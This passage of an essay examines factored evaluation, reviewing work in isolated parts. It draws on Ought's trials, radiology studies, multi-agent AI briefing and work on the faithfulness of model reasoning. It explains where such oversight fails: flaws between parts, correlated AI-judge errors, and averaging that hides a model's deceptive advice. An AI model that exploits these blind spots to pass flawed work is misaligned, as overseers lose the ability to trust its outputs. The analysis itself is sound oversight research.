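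The hospital's inspection reviewer faces a similar question about the supplier's six major deficiencies. A brief can define "major" and list the deficiencies, but it can't fully convey how much they would worry an experienced hospital pharmacist, because that depends on what pharmacists have come to expect of suppliers. The director would do better to have such a pharmacist assess the deficiencies than to write a longer brief for someone else. An AI reviewer may have learned some of those expectations from the large amount that pharmacists have written, but the director would need to test that separately.

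It is hard to tell from a failed brief which sort of knowledge was missing. Collins says all three feel alike to the person who lacks them and usually occur together. His first study followed scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, and he described the process as more like learning a language than gathering pieces of information. He later concluded that much of what they lacked was relational knowledge, which someone could have told them, at least a bit at a time, if anyone had realised they needed it.

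One way to find out is to show the sender the mistake. If the director reads the price reviewer's verdict and immediately says, "But we need weekly deliveries", the knowledge was relational and belongs in the next brief. A longer brief may not help if the director can say only that the verdict feels wrong.

Researchers who study offshoring disagree about how much documents can do. *Coordinating Expertise Across Knowledge Boundaries in Offshore-Outsourcing Projects* (Kotlarsky, Scarbrough and Oshri, 2014) describes two views of codification, the work of turning knowledge and experience into documents, procedures and models. On one view, people possess knowledge and can write it down, store it and hand it over, so good documents reduce the need for groups to talk to each other. The paper quotes the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who wrote that where an organisation has settled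 routines, its members must know their own jobs but needn't know anyone else's. Isolated review similarly depends on reviewers being able to do their own jobs without knowing anyone else's.

On the other view, knowledge grows out of what a group does together. A document taken outside the group loses some of what made it usable, and readers with a different background may misapply it. One earlier study of offshore software work found that exchanging documents was generally not enough to explain the rationale behind a piece of code. Kotlarsky and colleagues cite Leonardi and Bailey's carmaker study in support of both views, and it fits both. Slides with arrows improved the work, but Indian engineers still learned more when they could question the person who had made the model.

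Kotlarsky and colleagues studied the handover of IT support from the bank ABN AMRO to Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian supplier, with staff in Amsterdam and Mumbai. They argue that firms can codify the "knower" as well as the knowledge by recording whose expertise bears on what, so that people with an unstructured problem can find each other. Such a record differs from a staff directory that lists occupational skills. In the hospital, the brief for the product list could name the ward pharmacist who knows how nurses draw up each drug. This would help only if the reviewer suspected there was something to ask and was free to contact the pharmacist, which strict isolation forbids.

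Firms sometimes try to write a brief so detailed that the worker's own understanding hardly matters. Overseers can similarly rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. Both methods depend on someone noticing what the original left out.

### Briefing AI models

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model's brief contains less context. Their benchmark has 1,320 professional tasks in 44 occupations, based on real work by people with an average of 14 years' experience. The average task would take a professional about seven hours. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions along the way. The final prompts gave the model the full context and had been checked more thoroughly than most assignments managers send.

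For the test, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

The test was in some ways easier than isolated review. The researchers cut directions for finding data, but GPT-5 could still search the files, while the hospital's price reviewer has no storage plan to search. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people from the benchmark, so even the full prompts described work that is relatively easy to write down.

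In other ways the result may overstate the problem. GPT-5 lost to human professionals in the main benchmark mostly because of formatting errors, so some of the decline could have come from removing the formatting instructions rather than from misunderstanding the task. Newer models may also be better at working out what a sender meant. The test shows that a brief's details can matter to a capable model, but it doesn't separate the effect of details that explain the work from the effect of formatting instructions.

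AI developers now face the sender's problem in their own products, where one model often writes the brief for another. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a tool in which a lead agent splits up a research question and sends the parts to sub-agents. Early versions let the lead agent give short instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage". According to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, a summary of Anthropic's account, agents without detailed instructions duplicated each other's work, left gaps, or failed to find what they needed. Like the engineer in Mexico, the developers moved to detailed briefs, concluding that each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

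The hospital's brief for the price pages was "Check the sums in this price comparison", which has an objective and nothing else. A fuller version might read:

- Decide whether the 8% saving would survive weekly deliveries.
- Answer yes or no, and give the recalculated figure.
- Use the price schedule in the contract.
- Leave the supplier's inspection record to another reviewer.

This brief is much better, though the director could write its first line only after realising that deliveries affect the price. A template with four headings reminds the sender to fill in each one, but the sender still has to decide what the reviewer needs to know.

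Also in June 2025, Cognition, the company behind the AI software engineer Devin, argued against splitting work between agents at all. In an interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), co-founder Walden Yan compared handing over a task to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost as it passes from one agent to the next. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the company's argument, describes agents building a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The main agent divides the job in two, and one sub-agent misreads its part and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros.

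According to Cognition, sending each sub-agent a copy of the original request wouldn't fully solve this, because the main agent has made further decisions since receiving it. Many of those decisions are implicit in its actions, as a crash model's purpose is implicit in its mesh. Cognition therefore recommended giving sub-agents the full record of what the main agent had seen and done, not only a message describing the subtask.

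The two companies were building different things, which may explain much of their disagreement. Research questions often divide into fairly independent parts, while the parts of a program have to fit together. Both companies were describing their own products, so their accounts are better evidence of the problems they met than of how common those problems are elsewhere.

Cognition partly changed its position in 2026, ten months after the original argument. It now reports success with a narrower class of systems in which several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes at a time. This is encouraging for factored evaluation, because reviewers judge work without changing it. However, ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that training models to delegate and communicate with each other is still a challenge.

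Sharing the full record, Cognition's original remedy, would spare the sender from guessing what the receiver needs, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of dividing the work. If each of the hospital's twelve reviewers had to read all forty pages and the invoices, contracts and inspection files behind them, each would have the same oversized reading job that the director was trying to divide.

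## Judging one piece without seeing the rest

Even if the director divides the hospital report sensibly and writes twelve good briefs, each reviewer still has to judge one part without seeing the others. Researchers have tested how well people make such judgments, using volunteers who assessed arguments about film reviews and radiologists who interpreted scans without knowing much about the patient.

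### Arguments about film reviews

In January 2020, Ought published a test of factored evaluation based on reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that had to be either true or false with at least 90% confidence. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a small tree of subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, attacked each step with other quotations.

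The judges never saw the full review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was given that evidence. Both groups also saw the second expert's rebuttals. The second group had about 200 characters of quotations supporting the subclaim and 200 against it, from a review that might be 5,000 characters long. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

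Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. For 826 of these, people saw a claim with no argument. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. The judges therefore couldn't have done well just by guessing what a film critic would write.

The table shows the method's precision (the share of accepted claims that were true), recall (the share of true claims it accepted), and accuracy (the share of all claims it classified correctly).

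| What the judges saw | Settings | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | Tuned afterwards | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations | Tuned afterwards | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of a full tree | Tuned afterwards | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| One step of a full tree | Plainer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Ought turned several people's estimates into a pass or a fail by choosing which estimate to use (the lowest, the middle one or something in between) and how high it had to be, and these settings matter a great deal. After seeing the data, Ought picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. For full trees, a step failed if the lowest estimate was below about 23%, which came close to giving every judge a veto.

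This kind of tuning can make almost anything look good. Even the people who saw no argument had perfect precision, because the tuned settings accepted only two of their claims and both happened to be true.

At the simpler setting, a step passed if the 25th-percentile estimate was above 50%. The method classified 29 of the 49 claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have got 25 right, and tossing a coin for each claim would get at least 29 right about one time in eight.

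The judges noticed some bad steps. Nine of the false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the true claims. But judges often gave very different estimates for the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, with average estimates mostly above 50% even for false claims. This would worry an overseer, because accepting bad work is usually worse than checking good work twice. Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle.

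### Evidence missing from the page

Ought reviewed each mistake at the plainer setting. It counted nine false claims that the judges had accepted, although the published rates imply eight. In eight of the nine, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements, its criticism of Chinese communism and its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of the subclaims shows that the reviewer was excited about the spread of the political statement in particular, although together they look convincing. The reviewer was actually pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history.

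A very careful judge could have spotted that gap without the review, but reading the review would have made it much easier by showing what had pleased the reviewer. The second expert knew this, but the rules limited rebuttals to quotations, and no quotation could show that something was missing.

In other cases, careful judging would not have helped. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these lines might reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college, but the evidence for their age was scattered through the review.

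Ought expressed the problem in two probabilities, where *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The odds are better than 3 to 2 in favour of the claim given the quotation alone, but more than 9 to 1 against it given the full text of the review. The rest of the review therefore shifts the odds by a factor of more than 13.

A judge who sees only the quotation and answers 60% has correctly answered the question as posed. More judges or smarter judges would only produce the same answer more reliably. The hospital's inspection reviewer, who sees the inspectors' quoted finding but not the sentence after it, is in the same position.

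### What larger trees could fix

The judges also rejected twelve true claims. In six of these, the review supported the claim only indirectly. One review, for example, describes how a woman called Ruth puts up with a racist at work, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole gives a good impression of the film, but no single sentence is strong evidence of its quality, so the expert had nothing short to quote.

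Ought hoped that larger trees would solve problems like this one. An expert could give each scene its own subclaim and then add a step about the scenes' combined effect. Larger trees could also simplify steps that are too hard for one judge. In the Chinese example, one judge could decide whether the reviewer was glad that the film had spread, and another could decide what exactly the reviewer was glad about.

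The activists need a rule change as well as a larger tree. If rebuttals could be arguments, the second expert could write that the characters are too old for high school and cite the line about the college graduate. Ought proposed this change but had not yet tried it.

Other failures would probably remain however large the tree was. Five of the rejected true claims and three of the accepted false ones were ambiguous or doubtful to begin with, so someone needed to check the claims before building a tree. A tree also contains only the context that at least one of the experts thought to include, so extra steps won't add anything both experts overlooked. Under Ought's rule, each extra step is also one more chance to reject a true claim.

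Checking each part of a text separately can sometimes establish that something is missing. To confirm that a report never mentions a delivery guarantee, an overseer can give each page to somebody and ask whether it contains one, because a reader would recognise a delivery guarantee on sight. This method would fail for the review of Ruth's film, where a reader checking one sentence at a time for praise would find hardly any.

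The experiment provides little evidence that larger trees help. Compared with trees that had only quotations, the full trees led to one more correct acceptance and one fewer false acceptance, and some of their judges had slightly more text to read. The claims were also fairly favourable to the method, because Ought's staff wrote them, chose ones that suited trees of this size, and made sure they required little inference from the text. Today's AI models might miss fewer gaps in an argument than Ought's participants did, but they couldn't work out the activists' ages from those two quotations either.

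### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought's relay trial, in which programmers solved four of 40 puzzles, had a different problem. Each programmer could see all the notes and code that earlier programmers had left, but had only ten minutes to understand them and add something useful.

The trial ran from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteers. One volunteer later recalled opening a ten-page document full of earlier attempts with no clear next step. For a few puzzles, this volunteer needed the whole ten minutes just to read. The volunteer made the most progress when someone had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test of whether a number is prime.

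Players tried to make the hand-overs easier by labelling their notes so that others could tell which parts to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document instead of working on the puzzle. But errors were still hard to find. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in a single line of code survived until the last player. Each new player had ten minutes with a large program and no reason to suspect that line.

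Ought concluded that the relay was probably less efficient than having one person work alone. A player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one of these puzzles alone, whereas the relay used about 48 hours of work to solve four. These figures exaggerate the relay's inefficiency, because the players' effort was spread across many puzzles, 15 of which never had more than five turns. Ought didn't run a careful comparison, and players might have improved with practice.

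The trial suggests that giving reviewers access to everything isn't enough if they don't have time to use it. If the director sends the price reviewer the full report but allows ten minutes for the verdict, the reviewer will probably read only the price pages.

### Scans with and without the patient's history

Studies of radiologists test the same question. A doctor examines a patient and requests a scan, and a radiologist who may never meet the patient interprets it. The request may describe the symptoms and medical history in detail or hardly at all. Researchers have often asked the same radiologists to interpret the same scans twice, once with that information and once without it.

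Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, found 16 such comparisons. Overall, clinical information made readers more accurate, and it never made them significantly less accurate. The benefit was smaller when researchers used patients' real histories than when they made up plausible ones, so some of the experiments probably overstated how much the information in a typical request helps.

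Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* and reached a similar conclusion. In one study, radiologists looking for subtle fractures and dislocations were right 72% of the time when they knew only which part of the body was injured, and 80% when they knew exactly where it hurt. In another, radiologists detected 38% of abnormalities on chest X-rays when the patient's history was unrelated and 84% when it hinted at the problem.

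Telling radiologists why a scan was ordered had some of the largest effects on what they reported. When doctors asked whether a child's feeding tube was in the right place, 95% of reports gave the position of its tip, compared with only 4 of 13 when they didn't ask. In a study of neck scans, radiologists described problems with certain arteries in every case when asked about those arteries and in none when not asked. These radiologists had the entire image, but they left out the finding because they didn't know that anyone needed it, much as the hospital's price reviewer might not mention deliveries.

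Clinical information doesn't always help, though. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes a newer review of 22 studies, in which radiologists did better with a history in 15, about the same in six and worse in one. A history changes how likely a disease seems before the radiologist looks at the image, which helps only if the history is a good guide. In the chest X-ray study where detection rose to 84%, the history had also suggested all nine false alarms. In another study, five requests contained wrong information, and three of those reports became less accurate after the radiologists read it. Castillo and colleagues rated the quality of the research as moderate, with a median score of four out of nine.

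Evidence is divided on whether an overseer can get the benefits of judging both with and without context by collecting verdicts first and adding the context later. In one of the studies that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, radiologists looked for abnormalities in children's X-rays. Their accuracy was 0.745 when they read the history first, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.693 when they read the history after examining the image, which was not significantly better than the 0.675 with no history. The history apparently helped by directing their attention as they searched.

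*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) makes the case for waiting until a scan has been read before considering other test results. In its example, breast ultrasound was 4.6% more accurate when the reader could also see the patient's earlier mammogram. But the doctor treating the patient can use the mammogram whether or not the ultrasound reader did. It is therefore fairer to compare the mammogram plus an informed ultrasound reading with the mammogram plus a blind one. When the researchers made this comparison, the difference was much smaller.

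The two findings are compatible. Reviewers need context that tells them where to look before they start, because they can't easily recover what they miss. Context that only changes how much weight a finding deserves can come later, as long as whoever combines the verdicts has it. The hospital's inspection reviewer could list the supplier's deficiencies without knowing about its one late delivery, and the director could then consider the deficiencies and the delivery together.

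### Reading scans from another site

Some hospitals send scans to radiologists at another site, sometimes in another country. This practice, called teleradiology, is a form of offshoring for work that requires judgement.

In *Adverse Implications of Decoupling Teleradiology from the Electronic Medical Record*, Franczak, Mark and colleagues (2012) studied what remote readers might be missing. For 2,000 head scans from an emergency department, they compared what doctors had typed into the request with what radiologists could find in the patient's full record. The two differed in medical content for 49% of patients. In 9%, the raters thought the inadequate information was very likely to have harmed both the interpretation of the scan and the patient's care. The team's later paper, *In emergency departments, radiologists' access to EHRs may influence interpretations* (Franczak, Klein and colleagues,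 2014), required at least two of three raters to agree and put the figure at 6.1%.

Those figures are expert estimates of likely harm rather than counts of actual errors. Franczak and colleagues thought it was virtually impossible for emergency doctors to anticipate everything a radiologist might need, so they recommended giving radiologists the full record instead of asking the doctors to write better requests.

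Remote reading looks better in studies of actual errors. Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic survey of discrepancy rates in an international teleradiology service*, found 227 confirmed errors in 126,449 cases at their own service, a rate of 0.18%. They estimated that the rate of clinically significant errors was below 1% even after correcting for errors hospitals hadn't reported. But the service has an interest in the result, and it learns of most errors only if someone at the hospital disagrees with its report and tells it.

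*Discrepancy Rates in Acute Abdominal CT* (Redman, Ntampakis and colleagues, 2024) used a more independent standard, comparing reports on abdominal scans with what surgeons found when they operated. Remote radiologists made major errors in 4 of 40 reports, and the hospital's own radiologists in 7 of 31. The difference was not statistically significant, and the remote service worked out of hours, so it may have received different kinds of cases.

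Ridley, in *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads*, describes another study, in which remote radiologists reviewed more than 800 cases expecting to show that poor histories caused errors, but found no such relationship. They suspected that doctors write more when a case is difficult, which would make detailed histories look worse than they are. They also thought that experienced radiologists may not need much history in an emergency.

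Malpractice claims seem to support the opposite conclusion. Communication failures featured in 26% of US claims involving teleradiology and 13% of other radiology claims, according to figures that Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Teleradiology and malpractice*. The authors, some of whom work in teleradiology, point out that nobody matched the two groups for type of scan, urgency or time of day. Remote readers often cover nights and emergencies, when communication is harder anyway.

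These results suggest that expert reviewers can often do well with little background information, at least when they can see most of the evidence. A remote radiologist has years of training and sees the whole scan. Ought's judges had neither expertise in the subject nor the whole text, and the carmaker's engineers in India had the whole model but less experience. The hospital's reviewers will probably do best on parts such as the dosing data, where a pharmacist can see nearly everything that matters on the page.

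### What isolation protects against

Keeping reviewers apart also prevents some errors, such as repeating an earlier conclusion. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* describes a radiologist who measured two liver tumours across nine scans, comparing the scans in order, and concluded that the disease was stable. When someone compared the scans from the second and eighth visits directly, the tumours had clearly grown. Radiologists working through scans in sequence tend to confirm the previous measurement, even though measuring a tumour seems objective. *Why we still miss breast cancers* similarly identifies overreliance on earlier reports as one reason radiologists stick to a mistaken diagnosis.

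Shared context can also make agreement less informative. In *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography*, readers assessed X-rays of a joint at the base of the spine for signs of inflammatory disease. Their agreement on the right-hand joint rose from 0.534 to 0.774 when they had clinical information, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that information included the patient's diagnosis with the disease, which could have pushed them all towards the same reading. Similarly, if the hospital's reviewers all knew that the director wanted to switch suppliers, twelve favourable verdicts would be weaker evidence.

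Independent reviewers can catch each other's mistakes if they review the same piece. In *Utility of contemporaneous dual read in the setting of emergency teleradiology reporting*, having two radiologists report on the same emergency scan revealed errors in 3.8% of cases. The hospital's twelve reviewers are also independent, but each has a different part, so none of them can catch another's mistake.

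### Isolated subquestions in AI models

AI models are also prone to adopting a conclusion that is already in front of them. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether isolation reduces this tendency. They were concerned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, in which case an overseer learns little from checking the reasoning. They called reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

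The researchers compared three ways for a model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In step-by-step reasoning, the model wrote out its thoughts and then answered. In the second method, it split the question into subquestions and answered them all in the same context, where it could still see the original question. In the third, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, one copy of the model said when The Shins formed and another said when Paramore did. Neither copy saw the original question. The model then received both dates and answered.

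| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions together | Subquestions isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Answers that changed after someone planted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

A high figure in the last row is good, because it suggests that the answer really depended on the reasoning.

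The middle row is the best evidence for isolation. Splitting the question without isolating the parts made the model more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion, so the improvement with isolation came from hiding the suggestion. Some of the suggestion's influence remained, probably because the model saw the original question again when it combined the answers. In a different test, where the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A", the three methods did about equally well.

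Answering subquestions in isolation lowered the model's accuracy by about four points compared with ordinary reasoning. Without any written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so isolated subquestions kept only about a third of the benefit of reasoning. Missing context was at least part of the problem. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the original question, got no useful reply, and then repeated it.

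The experiment used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, which is several generations old. The accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models, but the trade-off may well persist, because leaving context out of a subquestion can remove useful facts as well as misleading suggestions.

### Irrelevant surroundings and shorter reasoning

Isolation helps more recent models for another reason. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev showed in *Reasoning Shift* (April 2026) that irrelevant text makes models reason less about a problem, even when the problem is self-contained. They gave five models 400 Olympiad-level mathematics problems under four conditions: alone, together with a second problem, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, and after an earlier exchange about a different problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

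| Model | Alone | With a second problem | After Shakespeare | After another exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 52.8 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 67.0 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 |

Every model did best when the prompt contained only the problem. The models also usually wrote much less reasoning when the prompt included other material. The largest drop was on a set of graduate-level science questions, where Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% less when the questions followed an earlier exchange.

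The models mostly cut back on checking. After Shakespeare, one model's reasoning was 12% shorter up to the first possible answer and 36% shorter from there on. The models didn't seem confused. In the sample that the researchers read, the reasoning included a brief remark that the Shakespeare was irrelevant, then continued with the problem.

To confirm that the surrounding text was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and had the model continue. The model finished reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained no irrelevant text and 46% of the time when it contained 16,000 tokens of it, although the reasoning up to that point was identical.

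A prompt demanding maximum effort helped only a little. It made gpt-oss-120b write more in every condition, but the model's reasoning was still about half as long when Shakespeare's plays came before the problem as when they were absent. Training another model on examples with irrelevant text restored its reasoning to nearly full length but did not fully restore its accuracy. Removing the distracting text worked better for Gemma 4. When the researchers added an instruction to check everything again to its reasoning from the Shakespeare condition, it scored 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and 71.8% without them, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone.

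The losses were mainly on medium and hard problems, and the test was artificial. Rodionov and colleagues chose obviously irrelevant material, whereas the other parts of a hospital report are at least about the same purchase. An overseer's situation may be closer to their test with pairs of problems, where accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 20 points when a model had to solve two at once. Giving one AI reviewer both the price pages and the storage plan lets it see the link between them, but could make it less careful with each.

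The Olympiad problems contained everything needed to solve them, so isolating them could remove only distractions. The hospital's price pages are also enough for a reviewer checking the sums, but a reviewer deciding whether the hospital would really save 8% needs the storage plan too, even though it is distracting.

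## Combining the verdicts: when every piece passes and the whole is wrong

The director now has to turn twelve verdicts into one decision. The simplest rule is to accept the report only if all twelve reviewers pass their parts, much as Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. This rule rejects many sound reports because the reviewers' small chances of wrongly failing a part add up, and it still misses flaws that lie between the parts.

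### The arithmetic of twelve verdicts

Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects sound work with probability *a*. If the reviewers' errors are independent, a sound report with *n* parts passes with probability

(1 − *a*)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 0.1 chance (*a*) of rejecting a sound part, a sound report has a 0.66 chance of passing with four parts, 0.35 with ten and 0.28 with the hospital's twelve. For nine in ten sound reports to pass, the hospital's reviewers would have to wrongly reject fewer than 1% of sound parts.

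Now suppose the report has exactly one flaw. With probability *q* it lies between parts, like the clash between the bulk orders and the cold room, and no isolated reviewer can see it. Otherwise it lies within one part, and the reviewer of that part misses it with probability *b*. The chance that nobody notices the flaw is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*

If a fifth of flaws lie between parts and reviewers miss 30% of the others, 44% of flaws go unnoticed. This falls to 28% if reviewers miss only 10%, and to 20% if they miss none. It can't fall below *q*, the share of flaws that lie between parts, however much the director spends on reviewers. As the reviewers improve, the share of unnoticed flaws that lie between parts rises from 45% to 71% and then to 100%.

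Nobody knows *q* for a report like the hospital's, and it could rise if an AI system were trained on the reviewers' verdicts, because that training would penalise flaws within parts but not flaws between them. The other term, *b*, could be high for obfuscated arguments, whose faulty step nobody can locate. A false alarm about another part may stop a flawed report by luck, but the flaw will still be there after the director has dealt with the alarm.

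Real reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, especially if the reviewers are copies of one AI model. Correlated errors can help a sound report pass. If all twelve reviewers always make their mistakes together, the report passes 90% of the time instead of 28%. But correlated errors are dangerous when a report has several flaws. If two reviewers each miss the flaw in their own part 20% of the time, they both miss 4% of the time when their errors are independent, and up to 20% when they aren't.

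Correlation also reduces the benefit of assigning several reviewers to the same part. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula divides the number of judges by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other judges:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges therefore provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as three and a half independent ones, and choosing models from different families or varying the prompts did not remove the shared errors.

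### Weakest links and averages

Because the all-must-pass rule rejects so much sound work, many designers soften it. Automated fact-checking systems, which often split a text into claims and score each one, offer several alternatives. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) combined the scores using the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and accepted anything above 0.5. A low score reduces the harmonic mean more than it reduces an ordinary average. They decided against using the lowest score because a single mistake by the checker could decide the result.

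Suppose eleven of the hospital's reviewers score their parts 0.95 and the pharmacist checking the doses gives 0.10.

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.10 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.56 |
| Average with the dosing part counted five times | 0.68 |
| Plain average | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the report is rejected only if its overall score is the lowest score of any part. The harmonic mean would also have rejected it if it had nine parts or fewer, so the same dosing error passes when the author adds three sound chapters.

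Weighting the parts by risk, as *VetScore* (2026) does with claims in answers to veterinary questions, would bring the average below 0.5 only if the dosing part had more than twelve times the weight of any other part. *DECOR* (2026), which scores AI responses for deception, describes a case where a model advised someone inventing an award to pick something obscure but plausible. That advice scored high for deception, but low scores for the rest of the response kept the total low. The total may have been fair in that case, but the same averaging could hide a serious problem.

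The director also needs context to choose the weights. A director who doesn't know how nurses draw up injections might give little weight to the product list, where the double-strength drug appears. A reasonable compromise is to give a veto to the few reviewers whose parts could harm patients and average the other reviewers' verdicts. With *a* at 0.1, two vetoes alone would stop 19% of sound reports, while twelve would stop 72%.

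None of these rules helps catch a flaw in how the parts fit together. If all twelve reviewers score their parts 0.95, every rule in the table returns 0.95. Even without such a flaw, that number is too optimistic for the whole report. If each part independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twelve are right is 54%.

### Majorities that contradict each other

The director could instead have several people judge each part and go with the majority. This can produce a strange result known as the doctrinal paradox. Suppose the hospital should switch suppliers only if the new supplier can deliver weekly and its products are safe on the wards. Three reviewers consider both questions:

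| | Can deliver weekly? | Safe on the wards? | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

A majority of reviewers can accept each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them, even if every reviewer is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem isn't limited to simple majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it treats everyone alike and settles every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

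If the director divides the review, the reviewers can vote only on the premises, because someone who sees one premise has no view on the conclusion. That isn't always bad. Suppose each reviewer judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, three reviewers voting on the premises approve the switch 80% of the time, while three voting on the conclusion approve it 70% of the time. If only one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly approves the switch 9% of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so 7% of the time. An overseer who mainly fears approving bad work therefore has some reason to prefer votes on the conclusion.

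The contradiction can be much more extreme with more parts. Suppose twelve pharmacists read a whole report with twelve parts, and each finds a different part unacceptable. Every part passes by eleven votes to one, yet all twelve pharmacists would reject the report. The director would have to read the objections, not just the tally, to learn whether each pharmacist made one mistake or noticed a real problem that the others missed.

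### True events in a false order

An account can be false as a whole even when every part has been correctly judged true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests for this. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event happened.

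The researchers made 1,303 test cases from existing summaries of television episodes and literary texts. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, listed each summary's events in chronological order, and a program shuffled the list. The model was then told to write a new story by adding the events one at a time, each taking place after the text so far. Each summary yielded four false stories of varying difficulty. In the easiest, 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5% to 15% were. Two people checked 200 of the false stories and found that nearly all changed the meaning while leaving the individual events intact.

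The test was whether an evaluator with access to the original source would score true summaries higher than false ones. On the measure in the table, 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Evaluator | What it checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Each fact separately | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text at once | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Each fact, then the order of events | 65.3 |

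FactScore also used GPT-4o mini, so the same model scored nearly 14 points lower when it checked facts one at a time. A stronger model wouldn't fix this, because the true and false versions contain the same facts, and even a perfect checker of single facts would pass both.

The researchers propose DoveScore, which scores the order of events as well as the accuracy of facts. It sorts facts into events and descriptions, since order matters only for events, and checks each fact against the source. It then compares the order of the correct events in the source with their order in the text. It multiplies the share of events that are correct by an order score, which is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a text has six events and four descriptions, all accurate, but 6 of the 15 pairs of events are in the wrong order. The order score is 0.6. Events have a weight of 0.6 and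 descriptions 0.4, so the total is 0.6 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, whereas a method that checks only facts would give the text full marks.

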